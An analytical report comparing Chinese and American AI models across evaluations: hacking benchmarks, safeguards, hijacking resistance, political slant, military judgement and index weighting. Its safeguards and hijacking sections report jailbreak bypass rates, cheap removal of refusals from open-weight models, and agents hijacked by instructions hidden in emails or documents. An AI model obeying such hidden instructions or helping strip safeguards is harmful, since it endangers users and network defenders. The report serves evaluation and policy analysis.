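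Leading models score close together on Vals AI's tests of professional work, which could mean that Chinese and American models are equally good at office work, or that the tests have become too easy to tell them apart. Harder tasks, such as preparing a full set of accounts from disordered records, would show which is true, but they take experts a long time to write and mark.

Long tasks are the hardest to test, since a single attempt may take thousands of steps and tens of millions of tokens. Chinese models have also tended to do worst on them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, did much worse in Arena's ranking of agents than on the Intelligence Index. The most detailed public evidence on long tasks comes from hacking tests.

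### Cyber operations

In July 2026 AISI published a study that measured the same models in two ways. The first part used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. Someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The finding is least certain at the expert level, where the skills matter most, because only eight of the tasks are that difficult.

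For the second part, AISI gave each model a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

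GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on individual skills and about seven months behind at combining them. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Both figures may slightly overstate the lag, since AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up to the open models. The simulated network has no defenders, so the test is more useful for ranking models than for predicting what would happen to a well-protected company.

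The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, published on 23 July, used the same network and added ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench covers 41 security flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, while the leading American models averaged 76. The most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, against an average of 20 for the leading American models.

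K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the attack on the simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But averages are a poor measure of danger here, because an attacker who can easily try again may need only one success. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in.

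ExploitBench's score for partial progress also matters, because a test that is too hard hides differences between models just as a saturated one does. If the benchmark had counted only full code execution, K3 and any weaker model would have scored zero.

The evaluators called their results preliminary. They could run only some tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do, although the public uses versions with the safeguards on.

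Tests of other cyber skills have put Chinese models much closer to American ones. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), separate evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. In CAISI's tests, the same model scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. Both results can be true because finding a flaw and building a working exploit for it are different skills. Which American model does best also depends on the test. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench but lost to it by five on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

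GLM-5.3 then narrowed the gap in building exploits. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, which does not by itself establish that it was as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that, like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which puts the lag on this skill near the short end of AISI's range.

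The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report in November that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The evidence supports this for building exploits, and AISI had already measured a four-month lag on narrow tasks in July. The evidence is weaker for attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind and K3 still fell well short of the best American models.

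### Safeguards

Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are part of the service around the model, such as a second program that detects and blocks those requests. Closed American models usually have both. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals unless they add their own filters.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models had much weaker safeguards than American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, when tested with public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers on phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models.

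Ten months later, CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. The model refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Yet it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building exploits but state no malicious purpose. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of how well protected the model is. On sensitive questions about biology, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

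Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks in the joint assessment. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the result fits what the two government institutes found for K3.

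For open-weight models, each of these figures is a minimum, because users can remove the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A low rate of harmful answers therefore offers some reassurance about casual misuse, but very little about misuse by a well-funded criminal group.

This affects the comparison of abilities as well. CAISI measures what American models can do with their outer safeguards off, and measures safeguards on the public versions. Both choices are sensible, but neither result alone shows what a criminal could do with a model. If an American model can build an exploit but its service blocks the attempt, a weaker Chinese model with no such block may be more useful to an attacker. An evaluator advising network defenders should therefore also run the hacking tests on the public versions, with every safeguard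 on, and report those scores beside the others.

### Resistance to hijacking

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries or documents the agent reads. CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, tests whether agents in a simulated office follow such instructions.

Chinese models have become better at resisting hijacking since September 2025, when CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than American ones. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. The automated search is probably the better test, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, but CAISI ran it for only one kind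 of malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

Developers' announcements are of little help here. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so a comparison based on the company's own figures could not have covered them. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Any test covers only some situations, so a model that behaves well in testing could still behave badly elsewhere. This is true of American models too, and testers have less opportunity to examine how a closed model works inside.

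### Political slant

NIST announced in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking showed how much such results depend on the language of the questions. The model's answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who used only English would have called it relatively uncensored. In Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so scores from the two evaluations are not directly comparable.

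The broadest study so far is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from Vals AI. It put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in five languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. It rated the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government plainly. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the evidence. Some models from other countries occasionally repeated official Chinese narratives. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger for Chinese models.

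Ozerov also found that Chinese models' answers generally became less favourable to China when he told the models they were working for a company in the United States. Running them in the software used for coding agents usually had the same effect. Forcing a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and it also made models more likely to reason about what the tester expected. A ministry that wants to know how a model will answer its citizens' questions should therefore test it in the languages those citizens use and with the instructions it will have when deployed.

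A count of refusals would miss most of the slant. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and were more likely to endorse the official position. Slant also appeared in some routine tasks, where models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A reader is less likely to notice such terms than an open argument about Taiwan.

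How a study defines slant matters as much as the questions it uses. NIST counted narratives that were inaccurate or misleading. Ozerov counted an answer as pro-China if it agreed with official Chinese positions, described the government favourably by the standards of Western liberal democracy or sided with government authority on a question of values. By that definition, a true statement can count as pro-China if the Chinese government also makes it. His measure suits a buyer who wants to know whose outlook a model reflects, and NIST's suits one worried about false information. Neither study measures slant towards the American government, so they cannot show which country's models are more neutral overall.

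### Military and foreign-policy judgement

Analysts have few direct tests of military usefulness, so they have inferred it from other benchmarks. *Red Lines* uses SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. In Huxiu's summary, leading Chinese models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored about 50 to 56 per cent on it, five to ten points behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the CNAS report concludes that such models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Software repair and this military work both involve following a long chain of instructions without losing track. But a commander has to act on reports that may be wrong, against an opponent trying to deceive him, whereas a software repair can be checked by running tests.

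Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real fighting since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. They scored the quality of each recommendation from 0 to 1 and checked whether it complied with the laws of war. The table gives their results for the six large models.

| Model | Country | Decision quality, wars between states | Decision quality, very unequal forces | Legal compliance | Refusals |
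|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 0.93 | 0.76 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | US | 0.89 | 0.73 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 0.86 | 0.69 | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 0.84 | 0.60 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 0.82 | 0.58 | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.77 | 0.51 | 75.6% | 5.1% |

Harder problems produced a wider gap, as they did in the school mathematics and PortBench. Claude's lead over DeepSeek was 0.09 in wars between states and 0.16 where one side was more than three times as strong as the other. But the results divide more clearly between closed and open models than between American and Chinese ones. Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, scored below both Chinese models on decision quality and legal compliance.

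The method may have favoured the closed models. The three AI judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) applied checklists written by military lawyers, but they were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues removed scenarios that models seemed to have memorised from their training data, but one of their checks works only on open-weight models, so scenarios that only a closed model had memorised were more likely to remain.

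Other questions have no right answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, varied which country was making the decision and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the options ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

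Baidu's ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and Z.ai's GLM did so most often, in 23 per cent. Both models are Chinese, so Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the developer's country. No model was consistently cautious. Google's Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 per cent, but also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent. GLM and Gemini each declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time.

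The answers were also unstable. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. More than three-quarters of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from questions on which it chose a non-nuclear option in another run. A tester who asked each question once could have formed a very different picture of how aggressive the model was.

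Results also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all eight models, 31 per cent of choices were nuclear when the decision-maker was North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when it was the United States. The earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Its most escalatory models included Alibaba's Qwen2 72B as well as versions of Llama and Gemini. Differences between the countries advised may reflect their nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

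Because nobody can mark these answers right or wrong, a study of this kind cannot measure a performance gap between the countries. It can show a defence ministry what a particular model tends to advise and how often that advice changes, but only for the model on its own, in English. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently, so a ministry would have to test the whole system it planned to use.

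## Tests written in China and tests written in America

Accountants, lawyers and insurance analysts apply different rules in China and the United States, so an evaluator who tests models on office work has to pick a country. In early December 2026, two indexes built around different countries ranked the same two Chinese models in opposite orders. Qwen4 Max led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 61.66 per cent to 60.88 on the American Vals Index. Kimi led by 49.93 points to 44.58 on the Chinese Knowledge Work Intelligence Index (CKII), which came out in a new edition on 4 December.

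NetEase's *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026), an article by the technology outlet 新智元, treats the reversal as a sign that American standards have long misjudged what Chinese AI can do at work. It dates the Vals scores to 3 December, though Vals AI already showed the same figures on 25 November.

### Why Qwen led on the Vals Index

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) combines eight tests, six of them private, in four sectors. Vals averages the tests within each sector and then weights the sectors by their share of American GDP: 8.0 percent for finance and insurance, 5.6 percent for the information sector (standing in for software), 1.2 percent for legal services and 0.5 percent for accounting and tax preparation. Dividing each share by the total of 15.3 percent gives the weights in the table. The table also shows the highest-ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are first and eighth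 on the index. The sector scores are averages of the test scores that Vals publishes.

| Sector | Weight | Qwen4 Max | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52.3% | 68.8 | 65.8 | 73.5 | 68.4 |
| Coding | 36.6% | 59.9 | 64.9 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| Law | 7.8% | 31.3 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Tax | 3.3% | 40.4 | 24.9 | 32.1 | 24.3 |
| Index | 100% | 61.7 | 60.9 | 70.1 | 66.4 |

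After weighting, Qwen gains about 1.6 points on Kimi in finance and 0.5 each in law and tax, and loses 1.8 in coding. Its overall lead therefore depends on law and tax, which together make up only 11 per cent of the index. Vals dropped a saturated test of case law in May and had no law sector until August. It added tax only in late September. With finance and coding alone, Kimi would lead by 0.3 points. Kimi would also lead if coding counted for more than about 45 per cent of the index and the other sectors shrank in proportion.

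Even Kimi's lead in coding comes from one test, where it beat Qwen by 15 points. Each model won one of the other two coding tests, by no more than three points. In February, Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) had already noted that an earlier version of Qwen did very well on financial tasks but struggled with coding. An index that gives finance more than half the weight favors a model with those strengths.

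The lead is also small compared with the noise in the tests. Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* (2026) gives margins of error of about 0.6 to 5 points on single tests for another Alibaba model. If each of the index's eight tests has a standard error of two points, the standard error of a model's index score is about 0.9 points, and that of the difference between two models is about 1.2. Two equally good models would then differ by at least 0.78 points about half the time. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models answer the same questions and a hard set lowers both scores, but it would have to fall by two-thirds before a 0.78-point lead became convincing.

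A buyer should treat the two models as tied on this index and compare their scores in the sector that matches the work. For American tax questions, Qwen's 15-point lead is large enough to justify choosing it.

### The Chinese index and the argument for it

The company 智能知识 (roughly, "Intelligent Knowledge") launched CKII. According to NetEase, the company's expert community has more than 100,000 members with verified identities, from fields including finance, IT, law and manufacturing, who design tasks, label data and evaluate models. The company therefore stands to gain if Chinese businesses decide that foreign tests are not good enough, and NetEase's article reads in places like an advertisement, but its argument still deserves an answer.

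One question in Vals's finance tests requires the model to go through two years of filings by Centene, an American health insurer, work out what share of premiums went on medical costs and decide whether policyholders are owed a rebate. Translating the question into Chinese would leave the company and the rebate rules American. An analyst at a Chinese life insurer who wants to buy more shares works from the firm's own list of holdings, the cash in transit and the ratios set by a 2025 Chinese regulation. Both jobs count as insurance analysis, but a model could apply one set of rules well and the other badly.

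Other professions differ in similar ways. American lawyers rely heavily on past cases, whereas Chinese lawyers work in a civil-law system based on statutes. American accountants work with US accounting standards and the Internal Revenue Service, and Chinese accountants work with Chinese standards and the state's electronic tax system. The two countries have different drug regulators, and Chinese hospitals must also deal with centralised purchasing.

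The choice of industries matters too. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Vals does not cover manufacturing. NetEase puts manufacturing at 26.6 per cent of China's GDP and 10.5 per cent of America's, so the omission matters in both countries but much more in China.

None of this shows that Chinese content caused the reversal. Kimi is better than Qwen at coding, so a Chinese index that gave software more weight could put Kimi first even if it had no questions about Chinese law. Kimi has also done well on a test of office work from outside China. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, second in July on AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models work through large collections of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets. Kimi K3 scored 1,543, and Claude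 Fable 5 came first with 1,574.

Kimi's 5.35-point lead on CKII is large enough that a test of ordinary size could detect it. If two models each solve a share *p* of the tasks on a pass-or-fail test, the number of tasks needed for a difference *d* to reach the usual 95 per cent threshold is roughly 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96/*d*)². That is about 670 tasks for the difference on CKII and about 30,000 for the 0.78-point difference on the Vals Index. Partial credit lowers both numbers, as does giving the models the same test. Anyone relying on CKII should first find out how many tasks it has and how it weights them.

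### American rules and the American lead

Qwen beat both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on American law and American corporate tax, and it was about level with Astra in finance. The Vals questions are most American in law and tax, so Chinese models should trail most in those subjects if American content were holding them back. The earlier Qwen 3.8 Max had come first of 23 models on Vals's Access to Justice Benchmark.

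Fable 5.2 led Qwen by 8.4 points overall, and about 6.7 of those points came from coding. Finance added 2.5, while law and tax together reduced the gap by 0.7. Most of the American lead on this index therefore comes from software, the sector where national rules matter least. NetEase objects that coding tests built from open-source projects differ greatly from the old, badly documented code inside Chinese companies. The objection is fair, but American companies have plenty of such code too, and one of Vals's coding tests includes modernising programs in COBOL, a language from 1959.

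The law and tax results do not divide neatly by country, since all four of the Gemini 4 models near the top of the index beat Qwen in both sectors. On one of the two law tests, Fable 5.2 scored only 5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 27. Differences that large between leading models may reflect how each one formats and completes long tasks more than its knowledge of the law. Qwen might also have a bigger advantage on Chinese law, which the Vals Index cannot show.

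### Chinese evaluation programmes

China's main testing programmes are broader than CKII. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass and the Beijing Academy of AI runs FlagEval, both general testing platforms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has its own tests, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, monitors the risks of advanced models. CAICT's former president, Yu Xiaohui, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities and "can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks". He thought they were weaker at harder reasoning and at using tools.

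Chinese evaluators also use many of the same tests as American evaluators. *LLM评测集*, the list of tests supported by the Chinese-language evaluation toolkit EvalScope, includes the American mathematics competition AIME alongside C-Eval and CMMLU, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge in Chinese. The list includes Chinese SimpleQA, a test from Alibaba and Nanjing University that checks whether models get facts right (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Because Alibaba makes Qwen, an outside evaluator who uses Chinese SimpleQA should check the result against a test written elsewhere.

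SuperCLUE ranks models on tests in Chinese. SenseTime, a Chinese developer, announced that its SenseNova V6.5 Pro had come first in China on SuperCLUE's December 2025 test of image understanding, with 75.35 points. The test had 20 kinds of task in basic perception, visual reasoning and practical uses. Developers like to advertise a first place "in China", but that ranking doesn't show how far the model is from the best American one.

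Chinese-run tests have not always favoured Chinese models. In 2024, Kelly Le reported in the South China Morning Post on SuperBench, Tsinghua University's comparison of 14 models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 led in several areas, including coding and understanding meaning, and the researchers found "obvious gaps" between Chinese and leading foreign models in writing code and operating in realistic environments. Tsinghua had some reason to hope for a different result, since its researchers had founded Zhipu, whose GLM-4 was one of the two best Chinese models in the test.

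The University of Hong Kong's business school has published a long series of comparisons that include both countries' models. *大语言模型推理能力榜* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning in Chinese. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall because it did well in both parts of the test, and GPT-5, in its automatic mode, came second. American models led each part, with OpenAI's o3 best at basic logic and Gemini 2.5 Flash best at reasoning about situations.

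The same group got a different ranking when it added images. In *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5 in its thinking mode 91 per cent, followed by two more OpenAI models at 90 and 87. Doubao was the best Chinese model at 85. The school's *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* then used much harder problems. Doubao, which had come first in the general reasoning test, came joint seventeenth with 20 points, and GPT-5 in automatic mode came joint fourteenth with 22. All three tests were set in Chinese, so language cannot explain the changes in Doubao's rank.

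The 2026 edition of the image study, *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, covers 28 models and uses original questions to prevent cheating. Foreign models were clearly stronger at logical reasoning. Several Chinese models ranked among the world's best, and Chinese models did particularly well on safety and compliance in Chinese settings. The safety and compliance result is useful to a company operating in China, but it reflects how the models behave rather than how capable they are.

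### The same task in Chinese and English

These rankings cannot show how much language matters, because the Chinese and English tests contain different questions. Jiang, Li and Miao assessed models in both languages in *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*. According to HKU Business School's *General Language Capability Evaluation Datasets*, the questions came from Chinese and English news, well-known benchmarks and users who filled in online questionnaires. The tasks included conversation, role-play, writing and translation. Drawing on material from each language makes the questions more natural than translating everything from English, but a lower score in Chinese could then reflect harder questions.

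CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in English, and MMMLU, a multilingual one. GPT-5 led DeepSeek-R1 by 2.3 points on the first (89.8 to 87.5) and by 5 points on the second (87.7 to 82.7), so the Chinese model did not gain ground on the multilingual test. This comparison is rough because the tests also differ in difficulty, and poor results in other languages could offset a good result in Chinese in the multilingual average.

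CAISI and Ozerov asked the same political questions in several languages and got noticeably different answers. This is the clearest evidence that language changes a model's answers, but ability may not change as much. A model may repeat an official position more often in Chinese because its Chinese training text contains that position more often, whereas the steps of a proof are the same in either language. Yu's claim of a Chinese-language advantage is plausible for writing and for questions about Chinese life, but establishing it for mathematics and coding would require a test that changed only the language.

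### National tests or common ones

The case for national tests is strongest when someone has to choose a model for a particular job. A Chinese insurer needs to know whether a model can apply Chinese insurance rules, and the model's rank on American tests is at best a hint. NetEase adds that companies and public bodies in China cannot use GPT or Claude. They have to choose which Chinese model to buy, so the gap between those models and the best American ones hardly matters to them.

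Where a test is written also affects how answers are marked. According to NetEase, Vals found that about 95 per cent of failed checks on its finance tests involved missing or incomplete work, and only about 5 per cent involved a plainly wrong statement. Whether something counts as missing depends on what a professional would expect in the finished work. A Chinese report marked against an American expert's checklist would lose marks for omitting a disclosure that Chinese law does not require. The checklist might also leave out a disclosure that Chinese law requires.

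A government estimating the gap between Chinese and American models needs to compare them on the same tests, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the tests. National tests also make it easier for a country, or a company that sells tests there, to choose subjects in which local models do well. American evaluators can do this as easily as Chinese ones, and weighting subjects by American GDP has a similar effect even when nobody intends it.

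Common tests are also biased, towards tasks that are easy to share and mark. NetEase cites an analysis of 43 benchmarks and more than 70,000 tasks, which found that tests of agents lean heavily towards programming and do not reflect the jobs people do. American models have their largest lead on the Vals Index in coding, so a suite made up mostly of programming would exaggerate the gap for an employer whose staff mainly write reports.

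Evaluators can therefore use both kinds of test, as long as they don't average the scores into one number too early. Tests of mathematics, coding and science need little national content, so both countries can share them. Tests of law, tax, medicine and public administration need separate Chinese and American versions, and evaluators should run models from both countries on both versions.

### Building a fair bilingual suite

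A fair suite has to separate the language of a task from the country it is about. The evaluator can do this by writing tasks about each country and giving every task in both languages. The table shows invented results for one pair of models. Each figure is the Chinese model's score minus the American model's.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Task about American rules | −8 | −6 |
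| Task about Chinese rules | −3 | −1 |

Switching the language to Chinese helps the Chinese model by two points, and switching to Chinese rules helps it by five. An evaluator who compared only an American test in English with a Chinese test in Chinese would see a seven-point swing and could easily attribute all of it to language. Anyone comparing Vals with CKII today has the same problem, and those tests also differ in their weights and tasks.

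Professional translators should translate some questions from Chinese into English and others from English into Chinese, so that neither language always gets the translated version. Specialists in each country's rules then need to check that the translation has not changed the correct answer. Legal terms are a particular risk, because a word-for-word translation may refer to something that does not exist in the other country's legal system.

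Running each national task twice, with and without the relevant regulations, also helps. If a model fails only when it has to recall the rule, an employer can fix the problem by giving it the documents. A database of laws will not help much if the model still fails when given the regulation, because the problem is then its reasoning or its reading of the language.

Choosing the tasks is harder than translating them. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a test with 899 questions in 261 narrow disciplines, or between three and four per discipline on average. Its designers asked experts to list the points that matter in each discipline, then chose questions to cover as many of those points as possible. Their method guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee applies to the experts' list and not to the discipline itself, so a bilingual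 suite needs lists from experts in both countries. The same paper warns that paying annotators a flat fee lets them agree with one another without properly checking. A suite that depends on a few specialists in Chinese tax law would be especially vulnerable to this problem.

The evaluator should publish every sector's score with its margin of error and let readers apply their own weights. A ministry in Beijing could then give manufacturing a quarter of the total weight, while an American bank could give it none. Vals already publishes enough detail for readers to do this with its four sectors, and that detail shows that its ranking of Qwen and Kimi depends on law and tax.

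## Choosing which models to compare and getting access to them

CAISI and Epoch AI both represent each country with one model at a time. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI defined a frontier model as one more capable than any earlier model from the same country, and Epoch AI uses almost the same rule. The rule suits questions about the most advanced work a country can do, but evaluators can apply it only to models they have tested. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes V4 as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, so a more capable model that CAISI had not assessed may have existed.

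### The best model or the field

The choice of American model also has a large effect on the measured gap. The table shows the leads of three American models over GLM-5.2, in percentage points, on the five tests furthest from saturation in CAISI's July results.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 36 | 19 | 17 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 26 | 31 | 9 |
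| PortBench | 38 | 36 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| FrontierScience | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 19 | 12 |

The average lead over the same Chinese model ranges from 12 to 25 points. The public could use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so those columns are the relevant ones for a company choosing a model. Anthropic had not opened Mythos Preview to the general public, but it belongs in any estimate of what American developers can build.

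An evaluator could instead take the best American score on each test, which raises the average lead to about 26 points. No single model has that set of scores, and the highest of several scores is usually partly luck. If three equally good models each have a standard error of 2.8 points, roughly as on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the highest of their scores will on average be 2.4 points above their true ability. Comparing the best of three American scores with a single Chinese model's score therefore inflates the American lead.

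Comparing several developers on each side shows whether a country's lead depends on one company. On Epoch AI's index, three Chinese models from April 2026 have very similar scores: 151.6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 150.2 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview and 149.9 for Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Among the American models out by the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Without OpenAI, the American lead over Kimi would have fallen from about eight points to five, so it did not depend on OpenAI alone. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order within each country is uncertain, as is Meta's lead over Moonshot.

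### Open models as a stand-in for China

Commentators often treat "open against closed" as the same as "China against America", as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) did in July. This is understandable, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. For the same reason, Epoch AI was not surprised to find that the gap between open and closed models looks like the gap between Chinese and American ones.

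The gap between open and closed models is still a different measurement from the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Part of the difference comes from how Epoch defined catching up. In the open-weight study, it counted an open model as having caught up once it was plausibly as good as the closed one, given the uncertainty in the scores. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months.

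The open-closed and Chinese-American comparisons overlapped less in 2023, when the United States also had strong open-weight models. Meta's Llama 2-70B, released that July, scores 113 on Epoch's index, while Baichuan-7B, a Chinese model from June, scores 90. Comparing open and closed models that summer would mostly have meant comparing Meta with OpenAI. American companies still publish the weights of some models, such as Google's Gemma, and Mistral, which also publishes open models, is French.

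Until recently, an evaluator lost little by ignoring closed Chinese models. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, for example, came out on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower. But Alibaba has also kept Qwen4-Max closed, and that model is level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Vals Index, so a list of open models no longer covers every model near the top of the Chinese field.

Government policy could widen this difference. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China has not yet decided how to balance support for open-source AI with security and control. Some observers thought Xi Jinping's call for open-source AI in July showed that Beijing had decided, but Webster points out that the same speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

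### Release dates and models held back

Estimating the gap between Chinese and American models in months requires one date for each model. Developers seldom announce when training ended, and Epoch AI's data has columns for publication and release dates but not for the end of training.

A model's announcement and release dates can be far apart. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. When Epoch AI calculated its average lag of seven months, no Chinese model had passed o3, so dating o3 from its announcement would have added almost four months to the lag at that point. But the version OpenAI released differed from the one it had shown in December, so the release date is the safer one to attach to the score.

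Most public estimates use release dates because outsiders can check them. These estimates measure the lag between releases, which can differ from the lag between laboratories. Suppose American developers keep a finished model for *a* months before releasing it and Chinese developers keep theirs for *c* months. Then:

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + *a* − *c*

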